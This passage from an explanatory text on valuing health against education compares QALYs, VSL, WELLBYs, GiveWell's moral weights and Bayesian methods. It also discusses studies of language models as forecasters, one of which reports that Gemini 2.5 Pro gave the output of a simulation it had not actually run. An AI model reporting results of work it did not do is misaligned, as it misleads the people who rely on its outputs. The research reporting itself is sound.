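Weights can also come from person trade-offs, in which respondents compare health outcomes for other people. In *Trading people versus trading time*, the median participant in one group thought that preventing 135 cases of paraplegia was as good as saving 100 lives. The same group's time trade-offs implied a figure of 176. The difference was not statistically significant, but a year with paraplegia gets a weight of 0.26 from the first figure and 0.43 from the second. *QALYs, Person Trade-Offs, and the Pareto Principle* argues that QALY and DALY models built on person trade-offs generally violate the Pareto principle, so they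 can favour one option even if everyone prefers another.

### Lives or life-years?

Both units count thirty more years for one person the same as ten more years for each of three people. In *Public preferences for saving lives versus life-years*, Parra-Mujica, Roope and colleagues (2026) tested whether the public agrees. They asked more than 14,000 people in 12 countries, including Britain, China, Brazil and Uganda, whether to give a life-saving COVID vaccine to a 55-year-old with about 30 years left to live or to one or more 75-year-olds with about ten years left each. They varied the number of older people so they could find the point at which respondents switched.

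If people cared only about life-years, they would switch at three. If they cared only about lives, they would be indifferent between one 55-year-old and one 75-year-old. About two-thirds chose the 55-year-old over a single 75-year-old, and on average people would give up about two and a half older lives for the younger one, according to the researchers' own summary, Gavi's *Would you save more lives or more years of life?*

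One way to fit this average is to add a bonus of about 3.3 years for each life saved to the years the person goes on to live. The younger person then counts for 33.3 and each older person for 13.3, which gives the ratio of 2.5. The bonus would affect the ministry's choice. If the clinics' 1,000 life-years come from saving 25 people for 40 years each, H is worth 1,083 life-years, and the schools match it if a school-year is worth 0.43 life-years. If they come from saving 100 people for ten years each, H is worth 1,333, and a school-year must be worth 0.53.

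But the average combines ratios that differed depending on who had a job. When both people had the same employment status, the ratio was just over two. When only the younger person worked, it rose above three, and when only the older person worked, many respondents preferred to save the older one. A government that took its rate from this survey would therefore have to decide whether to count the preference for saving people with jobs, which may be a prejudice.

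Philosophers disagree about the principle as well. John Harris argued that each life counts for one, so we should save as many lives as we can rather than as many life-years. Chappell, in *Against "Saving Lives"*, replies that saving a life only postpones a death, and that treating one more year for me as equal to twenty for you gives my interests far too much weight. The public's answer is between these positions but much closer to Chappell's.

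### What people pay to avoid death

Economists usually use money to compare health with goods outside medicine. The value of a statistical life, or VSL, is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of dying. Suppose workers demand an extra $1,000 a year for a job that kills one more worker in 10,000 each year. As Pethokoukis explains in *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, 10,000 such workers together receive $10 million for one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million, although none of them has agreed to die for that sum. The method assumes that workers know the risks, can choose other jobs and think sensibly about small probabilities.

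Economists can also ask people directly how much they would pay for better health. Mousa reports in *¿Cuánto valoras un año de vida?* that Danes offered about 88,000 kroner (about $24,000 today) for one more quality-adjusted life year, equivalent to a year in full health. In a Dutch survey, people's offers fell much less than they should have when the treatment became less likely to work. If someone will pay nearly as much for a 10 per cent chance of a healthy year as for a 90 per cent chance, the estimated value of a healthy year depends on which chance the survey uses.

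Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, use the VSL to measure how much living standards have risen. Their reasoning is that people who die lose the whole of their future well-being, so the VSL equals that well-being divided by the value of an extra dollar. Nobody can observe the value of a dollar in units of well-being, but interest rates reveal how fast it changes. People who are content with their savings must expect an extra dollar to be worth less to them in future, by just enough to offset the interest they earn, after allowing for impatience. This gives a short formula:

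growth in lifetime well-being = growth in the VSL + rate of impatience − interest rate

In the United States, the value of a statistical life (VSL) grew by 6.0 per cent a year in current dollars between 1940 and 2024. Trammell and Jones assume impatience of 1 per cent and an interest rate that averaged 4.7 per cent. These figures imply that well-being grew by 2.3 per cent a year, or about sevenfold over the period. If they assume that the VSL rises in proportion to income, the increase is about fivefold. Conventional calculations from consumption give only a doubling, but they ignore new goods such as antibiotics, which the richest man of the 1830s could not buy at any price.

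The result depends heavily on the interest rate. Trammell and Jones acknowledge that if the right rate is four percentage points above the return on Treasury bills, rather than one, well-being has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even in their main estimate, it has fallen by 0.5 per cent a year since 1980. They add that the VSL might have grown partly because people have become more afraid of death, for example because they no longer believe in heaven. The method also gives only a single total, so the ministry can't use it to work out how much of the gain came from clinics and how much from schools.

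Many people find a price on life repugnant, and the VSL doesn't account for whether rich or poor people bear a policy's costs. Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025), in *For Shorter or Poorer*, therefore compare lost years of life with years in poverty. They surveyed 20,000 people in seven countries about a drug that would lengthen their lives but either leave their households poor or halve their income. Their central estimate was that a year in poverty is worth 75 per cent less than a year out of it, so losing one year of life is as bad as spending 1/0.75, or 1.33, years in poverty. The plausible range was one to two years, and it was similar across countries and social groups. But the method counts people as either poor or not poor, so it doesn't count the benefit of making a poor person slightly less poor.

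### Life satisfaction and other broad measures

A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. Surveys ask people how satisfied they are with their lives overall, and researchers estimate how much illness, income or schooling changes the answers, so nobody has to compare two goods. A programme that raises 100 people's satisfaction by half a point for two years produces 100 WELLBYs, and so does one that raises 50 people's satisfaction by one point for two years.

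Britain's Treasury recommended a value of £13,000 per WELLBY in 2021, within a range of £10,000 to £16,000. It reached the £10,000 figure by dividing £70,000, its price for a QALY, by seven. Seven is the difference between 8, the life satisfaction score it assumed someone in full health reports, and 1, the score it assumed is equivalent to being dead.

Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2025) uses WELLBYs, each equal to one point of life satisfaction for one year, to compare doubling someone's consumption for a year with preventing the death of a young child. Valuing the first outcome only requires knowing how satisfaction changes with income. Valuing the second is the weak point, because someone has to decide which satisfaction score is no better than being dead, and dead people can't be surveyed. If the child would report a 5 as an adult, each year of life is worth 5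 WELLBYs when that neutral score is 0, but only 3 when it is 2. The method also assumes that a point means the same for everyone and everywhere on the scale.

Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and their co-authors doubt that life satisfaction captures everything people want. In a 2014 paper, they listed 136 aspects of well-being and asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of options that differed in several of them. If people are indifferent between six more points of one aspect and three more points of another, a point of the second is worth twice as much as a point of the first. Family, health, security, values and freedom had some of the highest weights, as did happiness and life satisfaction. In a more recent survey, the team asked 896 Americans to weigh goods as different as being able to climb a flight of stairs and living in a country that upholds democratic norms, according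 to AlphaGalileo's *Climbing Stairs or Supporting Democracy*. To build an index from the answers, we have to assume that respondents kept the aspects separate, because someone who chooses health to make their family happier has counted the family twice.

Fleurbaey, who defended the geometric mean in the Human Development Index, and several colleagues have developed a measure called equivalent income. Your equivalent income is the income that, combined with good health, would be just as good for you as your present income and health. If you earn $20,000 a year and would give up $8,000 of it to be rid of your back pain, your equivalent income is $12,000. A neighbour with the same income and pain who minds the pain less, and would give up only $2,000 to be rid of it, has an equivalent income of $18,000 and so counts as better off than you.

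The measure respects people's own priorities, but it depends on using good health as the reference. If life with back pain were the reference, you and your neighbour would both have an equivalent income of $20,000. Defenders argue that good health is the natural reference, because healthy people's incomes can then be compared directly. Schooling has no equally obvious reference.

Charles Jones and Peter Klenow used a related method to compare countries, applying one set of preferences to everybody. Microeconomic Insights' *Growth and well-being* gives their example of France, where income per person in 2007 was 67 per cent of the American level and consumption was 60 per cent. After they converted France's longer lives, greater leisure and lower inequality into consumption, France reached about 92 per cent of the American level. The adjustment for longer lives depends largely on the value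 they put on a year of life, which they took from estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL).

### Weights chosen for a decision

Officials who must choose between particular programmes can also set the rate themselves, for example by swing weighting, a common method in multi-criteria analysis. An analyst asks the minister to imagine a plan that adds no life-years and no school-years, and to say whether adding 1,000 life-years or 2,500 school-years would improve it more. The minister chooses the life-years, which get 100 points, and gives the school-years 80. A school-year is therefore worth 80/100 × 1,000/2,500, or 0.32 life-years, so the clinics rank higher.

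The question includes the size of each improvement because "how important is health compared with education?" has no definite answer. If the school programme doubled to 5,000 school-years and each year still counted the same, its points should double to 160. A minister who still said 80 would unknowingly halve the value of a school-year, to 0.16. In experiments reported in 1993, Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found that people adjust their weights much too little when the range changes.

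GiveWell (2025), an organisation that recommends charities, publishes its rates as a list of "moral weights". Doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1. Preventing the loss of a year of healthy life to disability counts as 2.3. Preventing a death counts as 84 for a newborn, 134 for a five-year-old and 86 for a forty-year-old. GiveWell also uses the DALY weights. It gives clubfoot a disability weight of 0.237, so curing one person of it for 50 years is worth 0.237 × 50 × 2.3, or about 27 units.

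GiveWell's staff originally supplied the weights, which in early 2019 were 48 for a child's death and 85 for an adult's. GiveWell then paid for a survey of people in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the results for 1,820 people, whose average consumption was $329 a year. After being taught about probability with visual aids, respondents said how much they would pay, in instalments over ten years, for a small reduction in their own or their child's risk of death. Their answers implied a value of a statistical life between $66,795 and $90,453, adjusted for local prices.

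In a second exercise, they took the role of a decision-maker and chose between programmes that saved lives and programmes that gave out cash. Someone who prefers saving one more life until the alternative is cash for 1,000 families values that life at about 1,000 transfers. The two exercises gave similar results overall, but people favoured young children much more strongly in the second.

GiveWell responded by setting both the child and the adult weight at 100, then used a survey of about 70 large donors to adjust for age. It says it remains "unsatisfied" with the result, which it describes as practical adjustments without a clear rationale. Doubling the weight on consumption would move some income programmes above its threshold for funding.

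Without local surveys, governments in poor countries usually adjust American or European figures for income, but the size of the adjustment is a guess. The US Department of Transportation uses a VSL of $13.7 million. For a country with a hundredth of American income, a VSL proportional to income would be $137,000. If the VSL instead falls by 1.5 per cent for every 1 per cent fall in income, the top of the range that Trammell and Jones cite, it would be $13,700. The survey's figures lie between the two.

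### The school programme in life-years

The ministry can now try to calculate r. It must first estimate what schooling does for people, because none of these methods gives a direct value for a school-year. Suppose an extra year of school raises a pupil's consumption by 10 per cent for 40 years, from $800 a year to $880 at the survey's prices. Suppose also that the clinics' 1,000 life-years come from preventing 25 deaths at age 40.

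- **GiveWell's weights.** The clinics score 25 × 86, or 2,150 units, which is 2.15 per life-year. If every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, a 10 per cent rise is worth 0.1375 of a doubling. Over 40 years this comes to 5.5 units per school-year, and r is 5.5/2.15, or 2.6.
- **The VSL from Ghana and Kenya.** A school-year brings in 40 × $80, or $3,200. Dividing the VSL by 40 years gives a life-year a value of $1,670 to $2,261, so r is between 1.4 and 1.9.
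- **WELLBYs.** Suppose doubling consumption raises life satisfaction by 0.3 points. A school-year then produces 5.5 × 0.3, or 1.65 WELLBYs. If the adults whom the clinics save report a satisfaction of 5, a life-year is worth 5 WELLBYs when being dead scores 0 and 3 when it scores 2. So r is 0.33 or 0.55.

The ministry may also want to discount later benefits. The table shows the effect of discounting at 4 per cent a year if pupils start earning in about ten years.

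| Method | r without discounting | r with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's weights | 2.6 | 0.86 |
| VSL from Ghana and Kenya | 1.4 to 1.9 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| WELLBYs, being dead scores 2 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| WELLBYs, being dead scores 0 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

(GiveWell's weight and the VSL already cover a whole remaining life, so only the earnings need discounting. With WELLBYs, the ministry discounts the life-years too.)

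Every row uses the same facts about the programmes, yet the highest rate is twelve times the lowest. E is better when r exceeds 0.4, so the schools are the better choice in the first two rows and the clinics are better in the last. In the third row, the choice depends on discounting.

The result also depends on the factual estimates. If a school-year raises consumption by 5 per cent instead of 10, the discounted VSL rates fall to between 0.24 and 0.32, which favours the clinics, while GiveWell's weights still narrowly favour the schools at 0.44. On Decerf and colleagues' central estimate, the schools are the better choice if each school-year prevents more than 0.53 years of poverty. All these calculations leave out any value education has apart from money, such as being able to read a novel or a contract.

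### Discovered or constructed?

One explanation for such different results is that people have a stable rate and each method measures it with some error. Another is that they have no rate until someone asks, and then construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, the psychologists most associated with this view, call this process the construction of preference.

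In 1988, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic asked people to choose between two road-safety programmes. One would limit deaths to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, and the other to 570 at a cost of $12 million. About two-thirds chose the first, so they apparently thought preventing 70 more deaths was worth an extra $43 million. The researchers then left out one of the costs and asked other people to fill in the amount that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4 per cent gave an amount that fitted a preference for the first programme. People seem to go by the more important consideration, in this case lives, when they choose, but pay more attention to money when they have to name a figure.

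The wording of a question matters too. Psychologists have found that people judge a policy by the years of life gained when its description refers to lives saved. When the description refers to lives lost, they consider how long the beneficiaries have already lived and give priority to the young. The order of questions can also matter. In a 1990 study by Karl Samples and James Hollyer, people offered to pay less to protect seals if the interviewer had asked about whales first.

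People also respond weakly to the number of lives at stake. In an experiment described in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, 25 participants said how much they would spend, up to £100,000, to save groups of different sizes. On average they offered £13,175 to save one person in their own country, £2,972 a head for five people, £721 a head for 32 and £7.04 a head for groups of more than 10,000. The last figure is not good evidence, because the £100,000 limit prevented offers above £10 a head, but few participants reached the limit for the smaller groups. A ministry that set its price from these answers would value a life 18 times as highly in a programme that saved one person as in one that saved 32.

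Defenders of the discovery view can point to results that agree with each other. Decerf and colleagues found similar rates in rich and middle-income countries, and whether people answered for themselves or for someone else. Excluding respondents who gave inconsistent answers changed the rates little. In Ghana and Kenya, two quite different exercises gave similar values for a life. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that in a new round of surveys for GiveWell in 2025, a Kenyan sample gave broadly the same answers as people had six years earlier.

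However, people can be consistent about a rate that started out arbitrary. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay. Students with numbers above the median offered 57 to 107 per cent more than the others. Yet nearly all the students, whatever their number, offered more for the better of two similar products. Similarly, a survey with a fixed design could produce the same rate every year because its starting points never change.

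The economist Charles Plott suggested, as a compromise, that people discover their preferences through practice. Someone who buys coffee every morning soon learns what it is worth to them. But hardly anyone has practice in trading children's lives against other families' incomes, so the answers to GiveWell's questions are among the least likely to reflect a settled rate.

Some people refuse to give a rate. In the 2025 surveys, about a quarter of respondents said that no number of cash transfers would persuade them to give up saving one more child. IDinsight tried several techniques for getting more realistic answers, but none made the answers more consistent. When the choice was between cash and access to family planning for a young woman, nearly everyone refused the cash. Some people who refuse may believe that life has absolute priority over income, while others may reject the question.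 If the researchers take a refusal literally, that person's price for a life is infinite, and so is the average. The median is finite as long as fewer than half refuse, but it treats a refusal the same as any other answer above the median.

The evidence favours the view that people construct their answers to questions like these, within limits. Nobody in the ministry would fund three school-years instead of H, however the question was worded. Framing and anchoring can influence the rate where people's values leave it open, as we should expect on the permissible-weights model. On that model, the way a question is asked could move an official from a rate of 0.3 to 0.5 without leading them into a mistake.

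An exchange rate between goods may be an artefact of the questionnaire, but doing without one would not spare a public budget from trade-offs. Viscusi, in *Pricing Lives: International Guideposts for Safety*, points out that no government can reduce risk to zero, so it must trade safety against cost. In *Research on Moral Weights* (2019), GiveWell argues similarly that limited resources make such questions unavoidable. Decerf and colleagues recall that during the COVID-19 pandemic the governor of New York called human life "priceless", which did not help officials decide how long restrictions should last.

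A government can make a single choice without a rate, as the ministry does when it picks a maximal option, but using a constant rate across many separate choices keeps them from together wasting both goods. Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated in 1996 that the United States could save about 60,000 more lives a year, at no extra cost, by moving money between existing safety and health measures. Their estimate compares only lives with lives, so it doesn't help to fix r, but it indicates how many lives can be lost through inconsistent spending.

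A constructed rate serves this purpose as well as a discovered one, and if it is public, people can object to it. If the ministry announces that it values a school-year at 0.5 life-years, a critic who prefers 0.3 can work out which programmes would lose their funding and argue about those. The critic could not do this if the ministry decided each case by instinct. But the ministry should also publish which decisions would change as the rate varies between 0.2 and 0.6, because otherwise readers will mistake 0.5 for a measurement.

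## Combining statistics with subjective beliefs

So far the ministry has assumed that the school programme would add 2,500 school-years. In practice it would have to estimate this number from trials, other countries' records and the judgement of people who know the schools. It would then be working with two kinds of probability, frequencies and degrees of belief. A frequency is the share of cases in which something happens, such as the share of past school programmes that raised attendance. A degree of belief is how confident someone is in a claim, such as the claim that this programme will raise attendance next year.

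Degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, even though they don't come from counting, as frequencies do. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, explain the usual argument for this, the Dutch book, which resembles the money pump. Suppose an official is 60 per cent confident that the programme will work and 50 per cent confident that it will fail. The official should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the programme works, and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it fails. Buying both tickets costs $1.10 and pays back $1 whether or not the programme works, so the official is certain to lose 10 cents.

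Bayes' rule shows how to change a degree of belief when new evidence arrives:

P(claim given evidence) = P(evidence given claim) × P(claim) / P(evidence)

The prior is the probability of the claim before the evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. Suppose an official thinks the programme is as likely to work as not, so the prior is 0.5. In the past, 80 per cent of programmes that worked had a successful pilot, and so did 30 per cent of those that failed. This programme's pilot succeeds. The prior probability that the programme works and its pilot succeeds was 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, and the prior probability that the pilot succeeds whether or not the programme works was 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.55. The posterior is therefore 0.4/0.55, or about 73 per cent. This calculation combines the official's own belief, the 0.5, with frequencies from past programmes, the 80 and 30 per cent.

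The same rule works for quantities. Suppose the ministry's prior for E is a bell curve centred on 2,000 school-years with a standard deviation of 500, so it sees about a two-thirds chance that the true number lies between 1,500 and 2,500. A trial then reports 3,000, with a standard error of 500. The posterior is another bell curve. Its centre is an average of the two estimates, weighted by their precision, which is 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation:

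posterior mean = (2,000/500² + 3,000/500²) / (1/500² + 1/500²) = 2,500

posterior standard deviation = √(1 / (1/500² + 1/500²)) ≈ 354

The prior and the trial are equally precise, so the posterior mean is halfway between them. A larger trial with a standard error of 250 would have four times the precision of the prior, and the posterior mean would be 2,800.

### Shrinkage and pooling

A prior can also come from data. When a ministry runs the same programme in many districts, it can use their average as the prior for each one. Suppose the programme yields an average of 2,500 school-years per district, the true yields vary across districts with a standard deviation of 300, and each district's estimate has a standard error of 600. If one district reports 4,000, its result gets a weight of 300²/(300² + 600²), or 0.2, so the best estimate for that district is 2,500 + 0.2 × (4,000 − 2,500), or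 2,800.

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls extreme results towards the average. The district with the highest result has probably had good luck as well as good schools, so a ministry that expected another 4,000 school-years there would probably get fewer.

Shrinkage matters most when samples are small. In *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?*, Arai, Selby and colleagues (2025) modelled side effects among 468 cancer patients at 125 clinical sites, an average of fewer than four patients per site. In their model, the estimate for a site with n patients gives that site's own average a weight of n/(n + β), where β is larger when the sites are more alike. If β were 4, the estimate for a site with four patients would be halfway between its own average and the overall one. For the largest site, with 27 patients, the site's own average would have 87 per cent of the weight.

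The ministry could also ask experts. If two experts' estimates are independent and each has a typical error of 500, their average has a typical error of 354, as in the update above. But experts tend to read the same studies, which makes their errors correlated, so adding more experts helps less. If the correlation is 0.5, the average of a hundred experts still has a typical error of about 355, no better than that of two independent experts. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) reports that a simple average has performed well in surveys of professional forecasters, but also that forecasters are often too high or too low together.

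When several experts each state a whole probability distribution, someone has to merge the distributions into one, a problem that *LLM-Prior* (2025) takes up for groups of AI agents with different information. Suppose one expert's estimate is 1,500 school-years and another's is 2,500, each with a standard deviation of 300. Averaging the two curves gives a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 583, which preserves the disagreement. Multiplying them, as if they were independent trials, gives the same mean with a standard deviation of 212. The ministry would be confident of a figure that both experts thought rather unlikely. Averaging is safer unless the experts have separate evidence.

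### Language models as estimators

A language model could carry out the update, supply the prior, or both. Filbry and colleagues tested whether models can carry out the update, using invented protein families so that the models could not rely on memory. They gave each model a prior, the test results and the probability of each result, then compared its answer with the exact posterior. Without a reasoning mode, the models were far off after only a few results, but recent open models came close to the exact answer when they used one.

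In a harder version that required simulation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the output of a simulation it had not run. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and its answers were nearly right.

The models' beliefs also depended on how the researchers asked for them. When Filbry and colleagues asked about related events in separate conversations, more than half the sets of answers were open to a Dutch book in almost every test. When they asked in a single conversation, the two stronger models gave coherent answers in at least 90 per cent of cases. An official who wants to use a model's probabilities should therefore ask for them all in one conversation.

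Correct updating is of little use if the prior is bad. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven language models to estimate population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes, and to give a 95 per cent interval for each. The intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44 per cent of the time. More capable models were more accurate, but extra reasoning did not consistently help.

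Overconfidence of this kind would lead the ministry to give too little weight to its own trial. If errors follow a bell curve, a 95 per cent interval that contains the true value only 44 per cent of the time is less than a third as wide as it should be. Suppose a model gives a prior for E with a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 150, when the standard deviation should be 500. After the trial result of 3,000, the posterior mean would be about 2,083 instead of 2,500.

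Hobor and colleagues used conformal prediction to correct most of the overconfidence. They measured how far the models' errors exceeded their stated uncertainty on 30 per cent of the questions, then widened the intervals for the remaining questions to match. The ministry could do the same with past programmes whose results it knows.

Newer evidence is more encouraging and concerns the kind of quantity the ministry needs. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked models to predict the results of economic studies, nearly all randomised trials, from their published plans. The most recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect from the other papers. In an older collection of development trials, predicting each study from a meta-analysis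 of similar ones gave 0.093, though the two sets of studies are not directly comparable.

The models also estimated their own uncertainty well. Five of the six had 80 per cent intervals that contained the reported result 75 to 83 per cent of the time, and wider intervals went with larger errors. Most of these models were newer than the ones Hobor and colleagues tested, but the task also differed, because Vivalt told the models to allow for sampling error in the trial. Studies with detailed plans may also be unusually easy to predict.

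A prior doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. *OpenEstimate* (2025) found that language models' priors were often no better than estimates from a handful of observations, but that combining them with data still tended to give more accurate results than using an uninformative prior. A prior's usefulness also depends on the alternative. Arai and colleagues compared priors from two language models with one from earlier medical research. They report that every model prior predicted side effects better, but in their own figures only five of the twelve combinations of model, prompt and randomness setting did better than the older prior, while six did worse and one did the same.

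Polling several models doesn't remove the errors they share. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) used panels of language models to estimate how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. The average estimates were accurate, but the models' ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. In Vivalt's study, repeated forecasts from the same model had an average correlation of 0.97, so even a hundred forecasts from one model are little better than a single forecast.

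A ministry that distrusts models' priors can still use their predictions inside a trial. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes how to use a model's prediction of each participant's outcome to reduce the noise in the comparison between groups. Poor predictions don't bias the estimate, because random assignment makes them equally poor in both groups, and in all but small trials they don't make it less precise either.

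### What data can settle

All these methods improve the estimate of what the programmes will do. Aragón (2026), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, uses a medical example to separate that estimate from a judgement of how much the results are worth. A patient called Larry will go blind unless he has an operation, which has a 70 per cent chance of restoring his sight and a 30 per cent chance of killing him. Larry scores each outcome from 0 to 100, once for his own well-being and once for his family's.

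| | Full sight | Blindness | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larry's well-being | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| His family's well-being | 100 | 0 | 60 |

Death scores above blindness for the family because Larry has a large life insurance policy. The operation has an expected score of 70 for Larry and 88 for his family, compared with 80 and 0 without it, so it is the better choice unless Larry gives his own well-being more than about 90 per cent of the weight. With a surgeon who succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, the operation would be better for both Larry and his family, and he wouldn't need to choose a weight.

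In *Value, preference, and utility in decisions* (2026), Aragón points out that scores like Larry's leave out attitude to risk, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities include it. Someone who prefers a certain $1 million to a 50% chance of $2 million may value the second million as much as the first but dislike gambling. Separating value from attitude to risk makes it easier to see whether people disagree about what outcomes are worth or about how much risk to take.

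The ministry could also choose without settling on a value of r if the schools would add few enough or many enough school-years. The permissible values of r run from 0.2 to 0.6. If the schools would add fewer than 1,667 school-years, the gain is worth less than 1,000 life-years even at a rate of 0.6, so the clinics are better at every permissible rate. If the schools would add more than 5,000, they are better even at 0.2. Between those figures, the better choice depends on r.

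Before the trial, the ministry's prior gave a 25 per cent chance that the true yield was below 1,667 and almost no chance that it was above 5,000, so the facts had about a 25 per cent chance of being decisive. After the trial, the chance of a yield below 1,667 is about 1 per cent, and a yield above 5,000 is still almost impossible. The ministry now knows more about the schools and is almost certain that it faces a hard choice.

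The trial was not a waste of money, because it could have settled the choice in favour of the clinics. A result below 1,333 would have brought the posterior mean below 1,667, giving the clinics the higher expected value at every permissible rate. The ministry could have worked out in advance that the chance of this was about 17 per cent. The actual result also strengthened the case for the schools, because the rate at which they match the clinics fell from 0.5 to 0.4. But even a perfect trial, or a perfect forecast from a language model, would leave two of the four permissible rates favouring the schools and two favouring the clinics if it showed a yield of exactly 2,500.

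### Averaging over exchange rates

The ministry can average over an uncertain number of school-years, so it might also treat r as an unknown and average over it. Suppose r is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, and E adds 2,500 school-years.

| | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| H in life-years | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| E in life-years | 500 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| H in school-years | 5,000 | 1,667 | 3,333 |
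| E in school-years | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

The two programmes tie when measured in life-years, but changing only the unit, to school-years, puts the clinics well ahead, as they were earlier with four rates.

Philosophers call this a two-envelopes problem, after a puzzle in which one envelope contains twice as much money as another, and you pick one and may switch. The other envelope is equally likely to contain twice as much as yours or half as much, so on average it seems to contain 1.25 times as much, and it seems you should switch. But by the same reasoning, you should then switch back.

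Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, attributes one version of the mistake to the unit of measurement. The argument for switching measures amounts as multiples of what your envelope contains, which is not constant. If the envelopes contain $50 and $100, switching gains or loses $50, but the gain counts as one unit and the loss as only half a unit. Ackermans proves that averaging such ratios is safe if we can divide the possibilities into cases so that the ratios are constant within each case and the unit has the same expected value in every case. Using the total in the two envelopes as the unit meets this condition, and each envelope contains half the total on average.

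The ministry is right to average in life-years if a life-year is worth the same whether r is 0.2 or 0.6, so that only the value of schooling is uncertain. It is right to average in school-years if the value of schooling is constant instead. You can check the answer to the envelope problem by counting dollars, but the ministry has no unit besides life-years and school-years in which to check its answer.

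Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* argues that whether the problem has a solution depends on the source of the uncertainty. In its example, we choose between helping one human and helping two elephants. If we have decided that a certain kind of brain activity is what matters but don't know how much of it elephants have, we can average over the possible amounts. If we are unsure whether an elephant's pain should count as much as a human's, we are choosing between different utility functions. Multiplying all of one function's values by 1,000 doesn't change how it ranks the options, but it can change which option does better when we average the two functions.

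Some uncertainty about r is factual. In the earlier WELLBY calculation, a school-year was worth 1.65 WELLBYs if it raised consumption by 10 per cent, and it would be worth about 0.84 if it raised consumption by 5 per cent. If a life-year is worth 5 WELLBYs either way, the ministry can average the two figures and divide by 5 to get a rate of 0.25. But it cannot learn from data how many WELLBYs a life-year should count for. *Not-knowing discussion #8* (2023), a summary of an online seminar, draws a similar distinction. When people disagree about how many marbles are in a jar, some of them have estimated wrongly, but people who disagree about how much money would compensate for the distress of being scalded by a hot drink may not have settled how to value distress.

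One proposed solution is to use the good we understand best as the unit. For example, some writers on animal welfare measure everything relative to human welfare, because we know from experience what our own suffering is like. This is less helpful for comparing clinics with schools, since we have experience of both health and learning.

Another approach is to rescale each view before averaging. Under the zero-one rule, every view gives 1 to the best option and 0 to the worst. If H and E are the only options, each is best at one rate and worst at the other, so they tie. If doing nothing is also an option, H scores 1 at the low rate and 0.67 at the high rate, while E scores 0.5 and 1. Adding an option that nobody would choose therefore breaks the tie, and H wins with an average of 0.83 to E's 0.75.

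MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, object that this kind of rule depends only on the extremes. In their example, Sophie has 1 per cent confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99 per cent confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is forcing ten billion people to live in agony. The rule treats a lie on the first theory as equal in badness to that outcome on the second. Under this rule, Sophie therefore shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family.

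MacAskill and colleagues prefer to rescale theories so that their scores have the same variance, a measure of spread. They argue that this gives equally likely theories equal influence when there is no fact about how the theories' units compare. They measure the spread across all possible decisions so that the result doesn't depend on which options happen to be available. But someone then has to decide how much weight to give each possible decision, and for the ministry this would mean weighting programmes it will never consider.

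The ministry could also use the geometric mean of the two rates, √(0.2 × 0.6), or about 0.35. H then ranks above E in both units, with 1,000 life-years against 866, and 2,887 school-years against 2,500. But this consistency doesn't make the rule correct, and no fact about health or schooling favours this mean over another.

Reducing Suffering recommends replacing the average with an imagined parliament, in which each view has a faction and the factions bargain over resources. If the ministry had several districts to fund, the factions could agree to put clinics where they do the most good and schools elsewhere. But the factions would have little to trade if the ministry faced a single indivisible choice.

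All these rules compromise between exchange rates without determining which rate is right. The ministry can still average over its uncertainty about the facts if it does so separately at each rate. Reporting E's expected value at both rates is more informative than reporting a single average, which depends on the unit.

### Storing ratios instead of one unit

Converting everything into one unit can also hide what the ministry does know. QURI, a group that develops estimation tools, gives an example in which $1 is worth between 0.001 and 100 minutes of healthy life to an average person, and $5 is worth between 0.005 and 500. Someone who saw only these ranges might think there was a one in three chance that $1 was worth more than $5. The ranges are wide because we don't know how to convert money into health, but the same conversion applies to both amounts, so $5 is always worth more.

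QURI therefore proposes relative value functions, which are code that takes any two items and returns a probability distribution for the ratio of their values. For $5 and $1, the ratio might be between 4.8 and 5, because each extra dollar may bring slightly less benefit. For $1 and a small risk of death, the range would be much wider. A conventional list of values in one unit is equivalent to a single row or column of the table of ratios for every pair of items.

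This would help the ministry compare H with H+. In school-years, H is worth between 1,667 and 5,000, depending on r, and H+ is worth between 1,683 and 5,050. The ranges overlap almost completely, but the ratio of H+ to H is 1.01 for every value of r. A function that stored this ratio would show that H+ is certainly better, and would still show that E is worth anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 times as much as H.

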